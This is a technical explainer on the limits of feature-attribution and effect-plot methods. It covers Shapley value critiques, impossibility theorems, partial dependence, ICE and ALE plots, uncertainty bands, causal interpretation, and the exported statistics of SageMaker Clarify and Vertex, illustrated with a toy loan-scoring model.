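A marginal value of zero is harder to interpret. Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors have argued since 2023 that exact Shapley values can be misleading even when the features are independent, which makes the marginal and conditional versions agree. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature that is relevant to a prediction can get a value of zero, while an irrelevant feature in the same table gets a nonzero value.

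"Relevant" has a logical meaning here. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that has no feature to spare. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give this small model, in which all four rows are equally common:

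| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, both features are 1. As long as x1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is, but changing x1 to 0 would raise the output to 1.5. So x1 is relevant and x2 is not.

The Shapley calculation starts from the average output, 0.75. Revealing x1 first raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Revealing x2 first raises it to 1.25, and then revealing x1 lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and loss cancel, so x1 gets a Shapley value of 0. Revealing x2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so x2 gets the average, 0.25. All the credit therefore goes to x2, even though x1 guarantees the prediction and x2 can't change it.

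The calculation is correct. The attributions are relative to the average output, and x2 affects that average through the rows where x1 is 0, which don't include the row being explained. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) shows how much such rows can matter. It replaces the outputs −0.5 and 1.5 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, where α is any nonzero number. The attributions become 0 for x1 and α for x2. If α is 100, x2 gets an attribution of 100 for a prediction of 1 that it can't change.

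*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) addresses the possible objection that these models are artificial. It proves that arbitrarily many true-or-false classifiers have similar problems. It also constructs models with numerical outputs that have them, including some whose output can't change abruptly when an input changes slightly. The proofs show that these failures can occur in many kinds of model, but not how often they occur in the models people train.

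### The proposed repair

Like *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, Marques-Silva and his co-authors blame the payoff function rather than Shapley's formula. They propose a payoff of 1 if the revealed features are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they aren't. The idea comes from the study of voting power, where a group of voters either wins or loses, and a voter matters if joining turns a losing group into a winning one.

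In the small model, x1 alone is sufficient and x2 alone is not. Revealing x1 therefore raises the payoff from 0 to 1 whether it comes first or second, so the new attributions are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. An irrelevant feature always gets zero because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient.

The new values don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the score, which a lender might need to know. Under the original loan score, 50 + 10·x1 + 20·x2·x3, all three features are needed to guarantee exactly 80 for the applicant who scores 80, so each gets ⅓. The applicant with a steady income, a large loan and no collateral scores 40, and each feature again gets ⅓ because all three are needed. The two explanations are identical, even though one applicant scores well above average and the other below. The ordinary Shapley values for loan size and collateral were positive for the first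 applicant and negative for the second. For a numerical prediction, someone also has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same.

Testing whether a set of features is sufficient can take too long for a complex model, so the nuSHAP software checks only a sample of rows. It accepts a set if every sampled row that matches the case on those features has the same prediction as the case. An insufficient set can therefore pass if the sample happens to contain no counterexample.

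Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and the SHAP package on eleven datasets. Their score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match and gives most weight to the top few features. The average score was 0.84 on a dataset with four features, but below 0.1 on one with 85 features and about 0 on images of handwritten digits. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which fits the last two results better than the first. The comparison shows that the choice of payoff can greatly change the rankings in practice, but it doesn't show that SHAP's rankings are wrong unless one already accepts sufficiency as the standard.

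### Is relevance the same as importance?

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges the objection that logical relevance is not the only meaning of importance, and that attributing a prediction to features and selecting a sufficient set may be different tasks. It answers that a feature can be of "paramount importance" for a prediction and still have a Shapley value of zero, which conflicts with how people have justified Shapley values. It quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

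This answer is only partly convincing. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's rule gives zero to any feature with no influence, but it doesn't rule out zero for a feature that has some. In the small model, x2 influences the model as a whole, since it changes the output whenever x1 is 0. But readers can easily take "influence on the prediction" to mean influence on this particular prediction, and for that reading the example is a fair warning.

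*Null importance* (2026) separates several other meanings of relevance, including a causal one, under which a feature is relevant if setting it to a different value would change the distribution of outcomes. A marker on the chest X-rays is not relevant in this sense, because swapping it changed the network's output but would not have changed the patient's health.

The critique therefore shows that a Shapley value of zero doesn't prove a feature was unimportant to the prediction, and that a large value doesn't prove that changing the feature would matter. It doesn't show that SHAP miscalculates the quantity it is designed to compute. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP, which seems reasonable where a conclusion depends on either inference.

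### What would happen if the feature changed?

People often want to know how changing an input would affect a model's output. A rejected applicant asks whether a higher income would help, and a developer asks whether the model responds to a mark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) proves that attributions can't reliably answer such questions for flexible models.

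A one-feature example shows why. An applicant earns $50,000 and scores 60. The baseline is an applicant who earns $20,000. With only one feature, additivity gives income the whole difference between the two scores. Here are three models the lender might be using:

| Model | Score at $20,000 | Score at $45,000 | Score at $50,000 | Score at $55,000 | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
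| A | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | +10 |
| B | 50 | 65 | 60 | 55 | +10 |
| C | 70 | 55 | 60 | 65 | −10 |

A small raise helps the applicant under model A and hurts under model B, but the attribution is +10 in both. Models A and C behave identically around $50,000, but their attributions have opposite signs. This happens because the attribution depends on the score at the baseline, which can be far from anything the applicant is considering. Conditional Shapley values have the same problem, because with one feature they equal the marginal values.

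The theorem generalises this example to every attribution method that satisfies additivity and a form of linearity. The linearity condition requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Marginal Shapley values meet both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slope along the path from a baseline to the case.

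The theorem applies to any case, any feature, any range around the feature's current value, and any two behaviours the model might have in that range, such as rising and falling. No rule for telling the two behaviours apart from the attributions can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. For any such rule, the guaranteed success rates on rising models and on falling models add up to at most 100%, the same total a coin flip achieves.

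The result has two main conditions. First, the background data must include values of the feature outside the chosen range, as the $20,000 baseline does. Second, the possible models must be flexible enough to have either behaviour inside the range and to vary as needed outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and attributions do reveal the direction of a feature's effect in a linear model. The proof is for features that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. It therefore doesn't directly cover the toy lender's yes-or-no answers.

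A guarantee has to hold for every possible model, but attributions might be more reliable for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. In a family of one-feature models too simple for the theorem to apply, the attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of randomly drawn models.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded what the model did, and tried to predict the result from the attributions. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as its slope, sometimes did much better on tables, though not on images. The experiments tested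 only neural networks, so they don't show how well SHAP would do on the tree ensembles it is often used to explain.

The mistake occurs in published research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that a value near zero isn't enough to justify this conclusion.

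Users can still find out what a change would do by making it and running the model again. This takes one extra prediction for a yes-or-no feature and more for harder questions. Bilodeau and colleagues consider how to test whether a model responds to a group of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark. If the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 predictions are enough to detect a meaningful response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number needed grows exponentially with the size of the group.

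Another response is to give shared credit to a group of features instead of dividing it among them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features also fail for much simpler functions, with just one group of correlated features, and recommends attributing to groups. Aas and colleagues propose adding the Shapley values of dependent features. In the original loan model, one entry of +20 for loan size and collateral together would be easier to interpret than two entries of +10.

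### How the columns are prepared

A developer could also combine loan size and collateral into one column before computing Shapley values. The new column, match, is +1 for a large loan with collateral or a small loan without, and −1 otherwise. The score becomes 50 + 10·x1 + 20·match. Every applicant gets the same score as before, so the lender's decisions don't change, but the Shapley values do. For the applicant who scores 80, income, loan size and collateral each got 10 points with the old columns. With the new columns, match gets 20 and income gets 10, so income drops from a tie for first to second.

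Analysts routinely make choices like this when preparing data. They group ages into ranges, merge small categories and split a category into several yes-or-no columns. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such choices affect SHAP rankings, using US census survey data from Virginia. One task was to predict whether each of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000 a year.

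Grouping age into ranges changed its importance rank by as many as 20 places for some people. The data had only eight features, but splitting categories into separate columns made the ranked list longer. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. Using more, narrower ranges made age more important again.

Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each grouping in these tests. A model that receives only broad age ranges may depend less on age, in which case the lower rank accurately describes a different model. The results show that data preparation affects the ranking, but they don't show that the explanation became less accurate.

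Other tests kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to the explainer. For one person in the income data, replacing the exact age with the median of its age range, one of 12, moved age from first to fifth in the feature ranking. An unusual age can account for much of the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction, and grouping ages makes it look more typical.

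Regrouping race had a similar effect on a second task, predicting public health insurance coverage for 25,524 people. When the researchers put Black and White people in one category and Asian people and everyone else in another, the importance of race fell close to zero, although the model was the same. The attributions still added up to the model's original decision in 98% of cases, so checking the total would rarely have revealed the change. Because the explainer could no longer distinguish Black from White people, the low value doesn't show that the model treats them alike.

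Splitting a category into columns can also make one feature look like several. Hwang and colleagues describe a medical model with separate columns for "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no". For a non-smoker, an explanation may assign credit to both columns or to only one, even though they contain the same fact. To measure the total effect of race, the researchers added up the attributions of all its columns before ranking it. A user who receives a table of split columns should do the same and ask whether the explainer used the columns the model was trained on.

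## What does a partial dependence plot show, and when does it mislead?

An attribution can't reliably show how a prediction would respond if a feature changed. A partial dependence plot (PDP) comes closer, because the software changes the feature, runs the model again and averages the new predictions over many rows. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the plot to interpret models built from many small trees, but noted that it works for any black box. The height of the curve at a value v is

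PD(v) = (1/n) · Σ f(v, rᵢ)

where n is the number of rows, rᵢ stands for row i's own values of all the other features, and f is the model's prediction. To find this height, the software writes v into the feature's column in every row, leaves the other columns alone, predicts a score for each altered row and takes the average. It then moves on to the next value of v.

The toy lender's score is 50 + 10·x1 + 20·x2·x3, where x1 is steady income, x2 is a large loan and x3 is collateral. The average score across all eight kinds of applicant is 40 if none of them has a steady income and 60 if they all do. The curve for income therefore rises from 40 to 60, and each applicant's own score rises by the same 20 points. The 60 also appeared in the Shapley calculation as the payoff with only income revealed. Every point on a PDP is a marginal payoff of this kind, so the plot shares some weaknesses with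 marginal Shapley values.

Friedman also gave a faster method for trees. It treats the other features the way path-dependent TreeSHAP treats unknown ones, so its result also depends on the order of the splits. The earlier rule gives 100 points only to applicants with both a steady income and savings. Half of the training rows have savings, so the full procedure puts the curve at 50 for a steady income. The faster method also gives 50 if the tree splits on savings first, but it gives 90 if the tree splits on income first, because 45 of the 50 rows with a steady income also have savings.

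### A flat line for a feature that matters

The curve for loan size in the toy model is flat at 50. These are the scores behind it:

| Applicant | Score with a small loan | Score with a large loan |
|---|---|---|
| Income, collateral | 40 | 80 |
| No income, collateral | 20 | 60 |
| Income, no collateral | 80 | 40 |
| No income, no collateral | 60 | 20 |
| Average (the PDP) | 50 | 50 |

The line is flat because the 40-point gains of applicants with collateral and the 40-point losses of those without cancel out in the average. A user might wrongly conclude from it that the model ignores loan size.

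The two effects cancel only because half the applicants offer collateral. If three quarters did, the curve for loan size would rise from 40 to 60, just as the curve for income does, even though the model would be the same. A large loan would still lower the score by 40 points for a quarter of the applicants.

Friedman described the average as a useful summary when a feature's effect doesn't depend too strongly on the other features. He added that the curve describes the effect completely if the feature's part of the formula is either added to the rest or multiplied by it. But when the parts are multiplied, the curve misses the effect if the rest averages to zero. The term 20·x2·x3 is a product, and collateral is +1 for half the applicants and −1 for the others, so the term averages to zero and the curve shows none of its effect.

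As a check, Friedman suggested drawing the curves for a few randomly chosen rows to see how much they differ. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) developed this into the *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot, which has one line for every row and no averaging. The first four rows of the table are the ICE lines for loan size. A centred version of the plot moves all the lines to the same starting height. In the loan example, this leaves two distinct lines, one rising by 40 and one falling by 40, because income affects a line's height but not its slope.

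With thousands of rows, ICE lines overlap so much that interesting ones can disappear from view (*VINE*, 2019). Colouring the lines by a second feature can make the pattern visible again. In the loan plot, the rising and falling lines would have different colours if the user happened to choose collateral.

A two-feature PDP sets two features at once and averages over the rest. For loan size and collateral, it gives 70 for a large loan with collateral or a small loan without, and 30 for the other two combinations. Friedman used such plots on a model that predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemicals and geological setting. When either gallium or zirconium was at its lowest, the prediction hardly depended on the other, but each had more effect as the other increased. In an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, predicted house prices depend strongly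 on house age where households average fewer than two people, and hardly at all where households are larger.

A model with 20 features has 190 pairs, so users need some way to choose which pairs to plot. Pairs that include loan size would be worth checking, because its Shapley value is +10 or −10 for every applicant even though its curve is flat. A two-feature plot can also average away interactions among three or more features.

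### Applicants who could not exist

PDPs can also mislead when features depend on one another. In the earlier example, applicants' answers about income and savings match in 90% of rows. To plot the point for a steady income, the software gives everyone a steady income, including the half without savings, and averages the model's scores. Half the inputs then combine an income with no savings, although only 10% of real applicants with an income have no savings. The model had few such people to learn from, so it may score them inaccurately. If it scores them 20 points too high, the curve is 10 points too high for a steady income, while the average score of real applicants with an income is only 2 points too high.

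Some combinations of age and years employed are impossible. A dataset might contain three applicants, aged 25, 40 and 60, who have worked for 3, 18 and 38 years. To plot age 25, the software sets all three ages to 25 and leaves years employed unchanged. The second applicant would then have started work at age 7, and the third 13 years before birth. At age 60 all three combinations are at least possible, so the left end of this curve is less trustworthy than the right.

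Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, tested how far inputs unlike the data can distort a partial dependence plot (PDP). The simulated data had 200 rows and two features, x1 and x2, that rose and fell together. The outcome was x1 + x2², so the correct curve for x1 was a straight line. Apley fitted a tree with 100 leaves. Its PDP was much too high at low values of x1, because the average included inputs with a low x1 and a high x2, where there were no data and the tree's predictions were far too large.

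Apley then added some noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 simulated datasets. The networks predicted held-out rows about as well as the noise allowed, but many of their PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful. Test scores don't detect this problem because the test rows don't contain the strange combinations either.

It is less clear which models are affected most. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) suggests that smooth models such as neural networks do worse than tree ensembles, whose predictions outside the data stay within the range of values in their leaves, but it did not test this directly. In a simulation by Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, boosted trees did worse than a smooth model made of splines (flexible curves). They used two interacting features with a correlation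 of 0.9 and fitted both models, well tuned, to 1,250 rows. For the first feature, the PDP's mean squared error was 0.28 with boosted trees and 0.005 with splines. The spline model suited the true formula well, so it probably still predicted well where it had no data, which seems to matter more than whether a model is smooth.

A distorted curve still correctly averages the model's outputs for the altered rows. Those outputs may help a developer who wants to know how the model would handle a mistyped application, but the curve shouldn't be read as a description of how the model treats real applicants. ICE lines also use these impossible inputs, so it helps to mark each applicant's real value on their line and trust the line mainly near that mark.

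Friedman warned that averaging only the rows that have the plotted value gives a curve that also picks up the effects of correlated features. In the earlier model, which uses income and ignores savings, applicants with savings average 58 and those without average 42, so this curve for savings would rise by 16 points. An ordinary PDP correctly shows a flat line at 50.

### Accumulated local effects

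Apley proposed a curve that avoids both problems, called *accumulated local effects* (ALE). The software draws it as follows:

1. Divide the feature's observed range into intervals, usually with about the same number of rows in each. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a rule-based prediction method, uses 20.
2. For each row, predict once with the feature at the lower edge of the row's interval and once with it at the upper edge. Keep the row's other values and subtract the first prediction from the second.
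3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.
5. Shift the whole curve up or down so that its average over the data is zero.

In symbols, the curve at v is

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ) ] − c

The first sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains v, and the second runs over the nₖ rows in interval k, whose edges are zₖ₋₁ and zₖ. The constant c centres the curve.

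If one interval covers ages 25 to 30, the model scores an applicant aged 26 with 4 years of employment as if they were 25 and then 30, but never 60. Suppose the model gives half a point per year of age and one point per year of employment. Each applicant's years of employment are the same in both predictions, so their effect cancels in the subtraction, and every difference in this interval is 2.5 points. The curve correctly rises by half a point per year. If an extra year of age usually came with an extra year of employment, averaging predictions only for the people of each age would give a rise of 1.5 points per year.

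In Apley's simulations with neural networks, the ALE curves were close to the correct answer in all 50 datasets. For the boosted trees, Heiß and colleagues found an error of 0.016 for ALE and 0.28 for the PDP. They compared each type of curve with its own true version, so the two errors aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. ALE also takes less computation, because it needs two predictions per row however many intervals there are, while a PDP with 50 points needs 50.

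Opposite effects can still cancel out in an ALE curve. In the toy loan model, each applicant's difference for loan size is +40 or −40, so the ALE curve is as flat as the PDP. When features are correlated, an interaction can also give the two curves different shapes. Apley works through a model that multiplies two positively correlated features, both averaging zero. The PDP is flat, but the ALE curve is U-shaped. When the first feature is low, the second is usually negative, so raising the first lowers the prediction. When the first is high, the second is usually positive, so raising the first raises the prediction. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful and advises looking at both features together. A two-feature ALE plot removes each feature's separate effect and shows only the interaction, so its heights don't mean the same as those on a two-feature PDP.

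An ALE curve can also mislead because it adds up steps estimated from different people. On a curve for age, the steps between 20 and 30 come from young applicants and those between 50 and 60 from older ones. If the effect of age depends on other features, the curve's total rise from 20 to 60 may not match the change in the model's prediction for any single person.

ALE also needs more data than a PDP, because only the rows within an interval contribute to that step of an ALE curve, while every row contributes to every point on a PDP. Heiß and colleagues trained models on 1,000 of 1,250 rows, then compared curves computed from all the rows with curves computed from the 250 held out for validation. With about 100 intervals, the smaller set had only two or three rows in each. Using it roughly tripled the ALE error for the boosted trees, from 0.016 to 0.047, while the PDP error rose only from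 0.28 to 0.30. Wider intervals contain more rows, but they blur sharp bends and bring back some of the unrealistic inputs.

### How much could the curve have moved?

Software often draws a PDP as a single line, which doesn't show how much the curve might change with other data. Part of this uncertainty comes from the rows in the average, since another sample of applicants would give a slightly different curve even for the same model. The error at each point grows with the spread of the ICE values there and shrinks as the number of rows grows. If a feature has no interactions, the sample doesn't affect the shape of its curve. In the loan model, any single applicant is enough to show that a steady income adds 20 points.

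The other part of the error comes from training, because the same algorithm would have produced a different model from different data. Only the first source of error matters when the question is what one fixed model does, as when a lender checks the model it already uses. Someone who wants to learn about borrowers in general also needs to allow for the second. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) gives a confidence band for each case.

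To build the wider band, Molnar and colleagues retrain the model about 15 times on random parts of the data. Each time, they compute the PDP from the rows left out of training. The average of these curves is the centre of the band. Its width depends on how much they vary, but the usual formula makes it too narrow because the retrained models share much of their data. They therefore estimate the variance of the average curve at each point as

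(1/m + n₂/n₁) · s²

where m is the number of retrained models, s² is the variance among their curves at that point, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of rows used for training and for computing the curve. The usual formula has only the 1/m. Suppose 15 curves have a standard deviation of 4 points at age 50, and each model trained on 63% of the rows. The usual 95% band would be about 2.2 points either side of the average, and the corrected one about 6.9.

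Molnar and colleagues tested this in simulations with 10,000 repetitions. Bands that should have contained the expected curve 95% of the time did so only 33% to 59% of the time without the correction, compared with 80% to 98% with it. Retraining more than about 20 times made the bands misleadingly narrow, because retraining adds no new data. The expected curve is the average curve this training method would produce, which may differ from the true relationship. If the method always smooths over a real bend, all 15 models will miss it and the band may still be narrow.

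The method was also applied to a random forest that predicted heart disease in 918 patients, using a version of the PDP that respects the dependence between features. The curve from a single model had a small bump around age 50. Averaging over 15 models smoothed the bump and widened the band, but the rise in risk around age 55 remained. At least part of the bump therefore probably came from the particular model.

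Bands tend to widen where there are few data. For example, *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) relates students' maths grades to their Portuguese grades, and its estimates are much less certain for Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17. Friedman put marks along the bottom of his plots at every tenth of the data, so that readers could see where most rows lay. Such marks matter more when the software spaces its points evenly. By default, SageMaker Clarify divides a numerical feature's range into 20 equal parts and plots the midpoints, according to Amazon SageMaker's *Explainability with SageMaker Clarify*. If incomes run from zero to $1 million, each part is $50,000 wide. Most applicants would fall into the first two or three parts, and the rest of the line would describe very few people.

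Practitioners disagree about whether to compute partial dependence curves from the training data or from rows the model hasn't seen. Heiß and colleagues found that using the training data added very little bias, even for models that overfitted, and that having more rows usually mattered more. For overfitted models, cross-validation often did better. It trains several models, computes each one's curve from the rows left out of its training, and averages the curves. These results come from simulations with few features and two kinds of model.

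### Curves from equally good models

Retraining one algorithm can't show what a different kind of model would have learned. If income and savings always matched, the earlier formulas 50 + 10·x1 and 50 + 10·x2 would give the same prediction for every real applicant, but the PDP for income would rise from 40 to 60 under the first and be flat under the second. No amount of data on such applicants would show which curve describes the world correctly.

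*Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) compares such models. It uses software that automatically builds many kinds of model, keeps those whose performance is within 0.05 of the best, and combines their PDPs into an average with a band. It reports the band's mean width and the share of the best model's curve that lies inside it. A low share means the best model uses the feature differently from its close competitors. That is a good reason not to draw conclusions about the world from the best model's curve alone, though the curve may still describe that model accurately.

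In *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this idea to 34,646 responses to a short mental-health questionnaire in Brazil. They trained 100 random forests, each on a random sample of the responses, and used the middle 95% of the curves as the band. The predicted risk of anxiety symptoms peaked between about 1 and 3 a.m. and declined from around age 50. For the most educated group, the band widened at older ages, probably because there were fewer respondents.

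All 100 models were random forests, and Cavus and colleagues set no accuracy threshold for including them. Their bands are therefore closer to the retraining bands than to a comparison between different kinds of model. The bands support the claim that the night-time peak isn't an accident of one sample, but another kind of model might still have produced a different pattern.

### When the curve has a causal meaning

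Cavus and colleagues suggest that the time of day may affect how people answer the questionnaire. Alternatively, anxious people may be more likely to be awake at 2 a.m. The curve could look the same in both cases. It shows how the model's prediction changes when someone edits the hour in the data, which may be quite different from what would happen if the same person answered at another time.

Molnar and colleagues, citing Zhao and Hastie, note that a PDP estimates a causal effect in the world under certain conditions. The main condition is the *back-door criterion*, which roughly requires that the model's other features account for everything that influences both the plotted feature and the outcome, and that none of them is a consequence of the plotted feature. The model must also predict well for all the feature combinations that the plot averages over, which is doubtful when features are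 strongly correlated.

Ordinary data rarely meet these conditions. The features Cavus and colleagues list are age, sex, education, hour, and weekday or weekend. None measures sleep quality, which could affect both people's anxiety and the hour at which they answered. In the loan example, doubts may have led staff to ask for collateral on small loans. If the records leave out those doubts, the curve for collateral partly reflects them.

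Adding more features can also make a causal reading of the plot less accurate. Suppose a health model uses both smoking and lung function. A PDP for smoking keeps each patient's lung function fixed, so it leaves out the harm that smoking does by damaging the lungs. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) addresses this with a method that uses a causal model of the features, supplied by the user. When the software changes smoking, it also changes lung function as the causal model predicts, then runs the predictor on the result.

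The user still has to get the causal model right. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) explains that observational data alone can't verify such a model or show whether the features meet the back-door criterion. An experiment can help. If a lender set loan sizes at random, nothing about the applicants could influence them, and a PDP for loan size would be much easier to defend as a causal estimate, provided that the predictive model left out anything that loan size affects.

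## What can exported attribution statistics reveal?

Some software, such as Amazon SageMaker Clarify, exports partial dependence curves and attributions together, and comparing the two can reveal things that neither shows alone. Google's Vertex Explainable AI exports attributions along with some figures for checking them.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. It closed Model Monitor, a companion service that tracks models already in use, on the same date. Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down a year later. Both companies direct users to the open-source SHAP package, which Clarify runs on. SHAP provides attributions and summary charts, but people who switch to it will have to set up their own drift alerts, perhaps from AWS's sample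 code.

### What the files contain

Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud document these outputs:

| Output | Clarify | Vertex |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions for each row | out.csv | featureAttributions |
| Attributions for the whole dataset | global_shap_values | Averages over the test data |
| Reference prediction | expected_value | baselineOutputValue |
| The row's own prediction | Not among the columns of out.csv | instanceOutputValue |
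| Errors | A message when the software could not compute a curve or a bias measure | approximationError |

An empty error field in Clarify means only that the calculation finished; the result may still be inaccurate. The reference prediction, which is the model's average prediction for the baseline rows, also needs checking. If the user doesn't supply these rows, Clarify creates them by clustering the input data and saves them in baseline.csv, so the user can check who the applicants are being compared with.

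The exported curves include the percentage of rows near each point. In AWS's sample output, the predicted value falls from 0.82 to 0.41 as income rises. The last four of the ten points represent only 4.5% of the rows, so the high-income end of the curve is much weaker evidence than the low-income end.

### Summary charts

A SHAP *summary chart*, or beeswarm, has one line of dots for each feature. Each dot is one row of data. Its horizontal position is the feature's attribution for that row, and its colour usually shows whether the feature's value is high or low. A *dependence scatter* covers a single feature, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. *Mean absolute importance* reduces each line of dots to one number. It drops the minus signs and takes the average:

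importance of feature i = (1/n) · Σ |φᵢ|

where the sum runs over all n rows. This number usually sets the length of the bars in a global ranking.

We return to the toy loan model, using all eight kinds of applicant as both the background data and the rows to explain. Loan size gets an attribution of +10 for applicants who want a large loan with collateral or a small loan without it, and −10 for everyone else. Its mean attribution is 0 and its mean absolute importance is 10. Income also gets +10 for half the applicants and −10 for the other half, so it has the same two averages and looks identical to loan size on a bar chart of either one.

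The beeswarm separates them by colour. All the dots at +10 for income have the same colour, because they are all applicants with a steady income. For loan size, the dots at +10 are a mixture of large and small loans, and so are the dots at −10. The dependence scatter shows this more clearly. It has dots at both +10 and −10 above "large loan", so something other than loan size must determine which one an applicant gets. If the user colours the dots by collateral, it becomes obvious that the attribution depends on collateral.

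The PDP for loan size, by contrast, is flat even though the feature's importance is 10, which is a sign of an interaction. With exact marginal Shapley values, if a feature has no interactions, revealing its value changes the average prediction by the same amount whatever else is known. Its attribution is then the height of its PDP at that value minus the curve's average height over the background data. For income, the curve goes from 40 to 60 and averages 50, which gives exactly −10 and +10. For loan size, the same calculation would give 0 for everybody, so the actual attributions of +10 and −10 require an interaction.

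The user can apply the same test to curves that aren't flat by drawing the PDP over the dependence scatter. Without interactions, the dots should follow the curve, apart from a vertical shift. Dots that spread out above and below it point to an interaction, but they don't show which other feature is involved or whether the pattern is sensible.

This reading requires marginal Shapley values. In the earlier model that used income and ignored savings, the conditional attribution of a steady income was 6 for applicants with savings and 14 for those without. A scatter plot of those values would show vertical spread even though the model has no interaction.

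Sampling error can also look like an interaction, because it can produce a small importance bar for a feature whose PDP is flat. Suppose a model ignores a feature, but the estimates of its attribution have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The errors average about zero, but the feature's importance is the average of their absolute values, which is about 1.6 points if the errors follow a bell curve.

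### What a global ranking leaves out

A feature that adds 5 points to every prediction has a mean absolute importance of 5. So does a feature that adds 100 points for one applicant in twenty and nothing for the rest. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) examined how much this matters by comparing the usual ranking by mean absolute importance with three others. The first used the range from a feature's lowest attribution to its highest. The second used the "typical range", from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which ignores extreme cases. The third counted how often a feature was among the three largest attributions for a row.

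One model was trained on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute attribution, at 0.73, compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. But capital gain was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. The usual ranking, by mean absolute attribution, would therefore mislead someone who wanted to know which of the two matters more for a typical person.

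A second model used health-survey data to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range. A few outliers probably caused the red cell count's large range.

Okeson and colleagues then showed all four rankings to seven developers who had used explanation tools before. Five of them treated disagreements between the rankings as something to investigate. One developer followed up a feature from the top-three ranking and noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which was probably a missing or mistyped value. The developers also became less sure of what the models had learned. All seven had seen the usual ranking first, so some of their doubts may have come from looking a second time. Still, finding a data error is useful, and the extra rankings take almost no computing because they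 only summarise existing attributions. The developers worried more about the time needed to study them.

People also use global rankings to decide which features to drop, but dropping a feature can be a mistake even when its importance is zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show this in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, using a model with two features whose data points all lie on a ring. The first feature has a Shapley value of exactly zero at every point on the ring, yet the predictions there clearly depend on it.

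The example works because marginal payoffs combine values from different rows, creating inputs off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the model's outputs for those inputs so that every attribution on the ring cancelled out. They solve this problem by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the attributions. The shuffled rows include the unrealistic combinations, so the feature's effect on those inputs now counts toward the average. They prove that an average near zero means the feature has little effect on predictions for the shuffled rows. The proof also holds for KernelSHAP, however inaccurate its estimates are.

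The ring is an extreme case, and the proof doesn't show how often trained models behave like this. Shuffling might also give a feature high importance only because of how the model treats applicants who could never exist. When deciding which features to drop, that is the safer mistake, because at worst it leads to keeping an unnecessary column.

### The right total with the wrong parts

Users can check each row for additivity: the reference prediction plus the attributions should equal the model's prediction. For the applicant with a steady income, a large loan and collateral, 50 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 80. But attributions of 30, 0 and 0 also add up to 80, and they would suggest that only income mattered, although withdrawing the collateral would lower the prediction by 40 points. In a model with 20 features, 19 of the attributions could be any numbers, and the row would still pass if the last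 one made up the difference.

The test is especially weak for KernelSHAP, the method Clarify uses, because its regression forces the attributions to add up to the correct total no matter how few subsets it samples.

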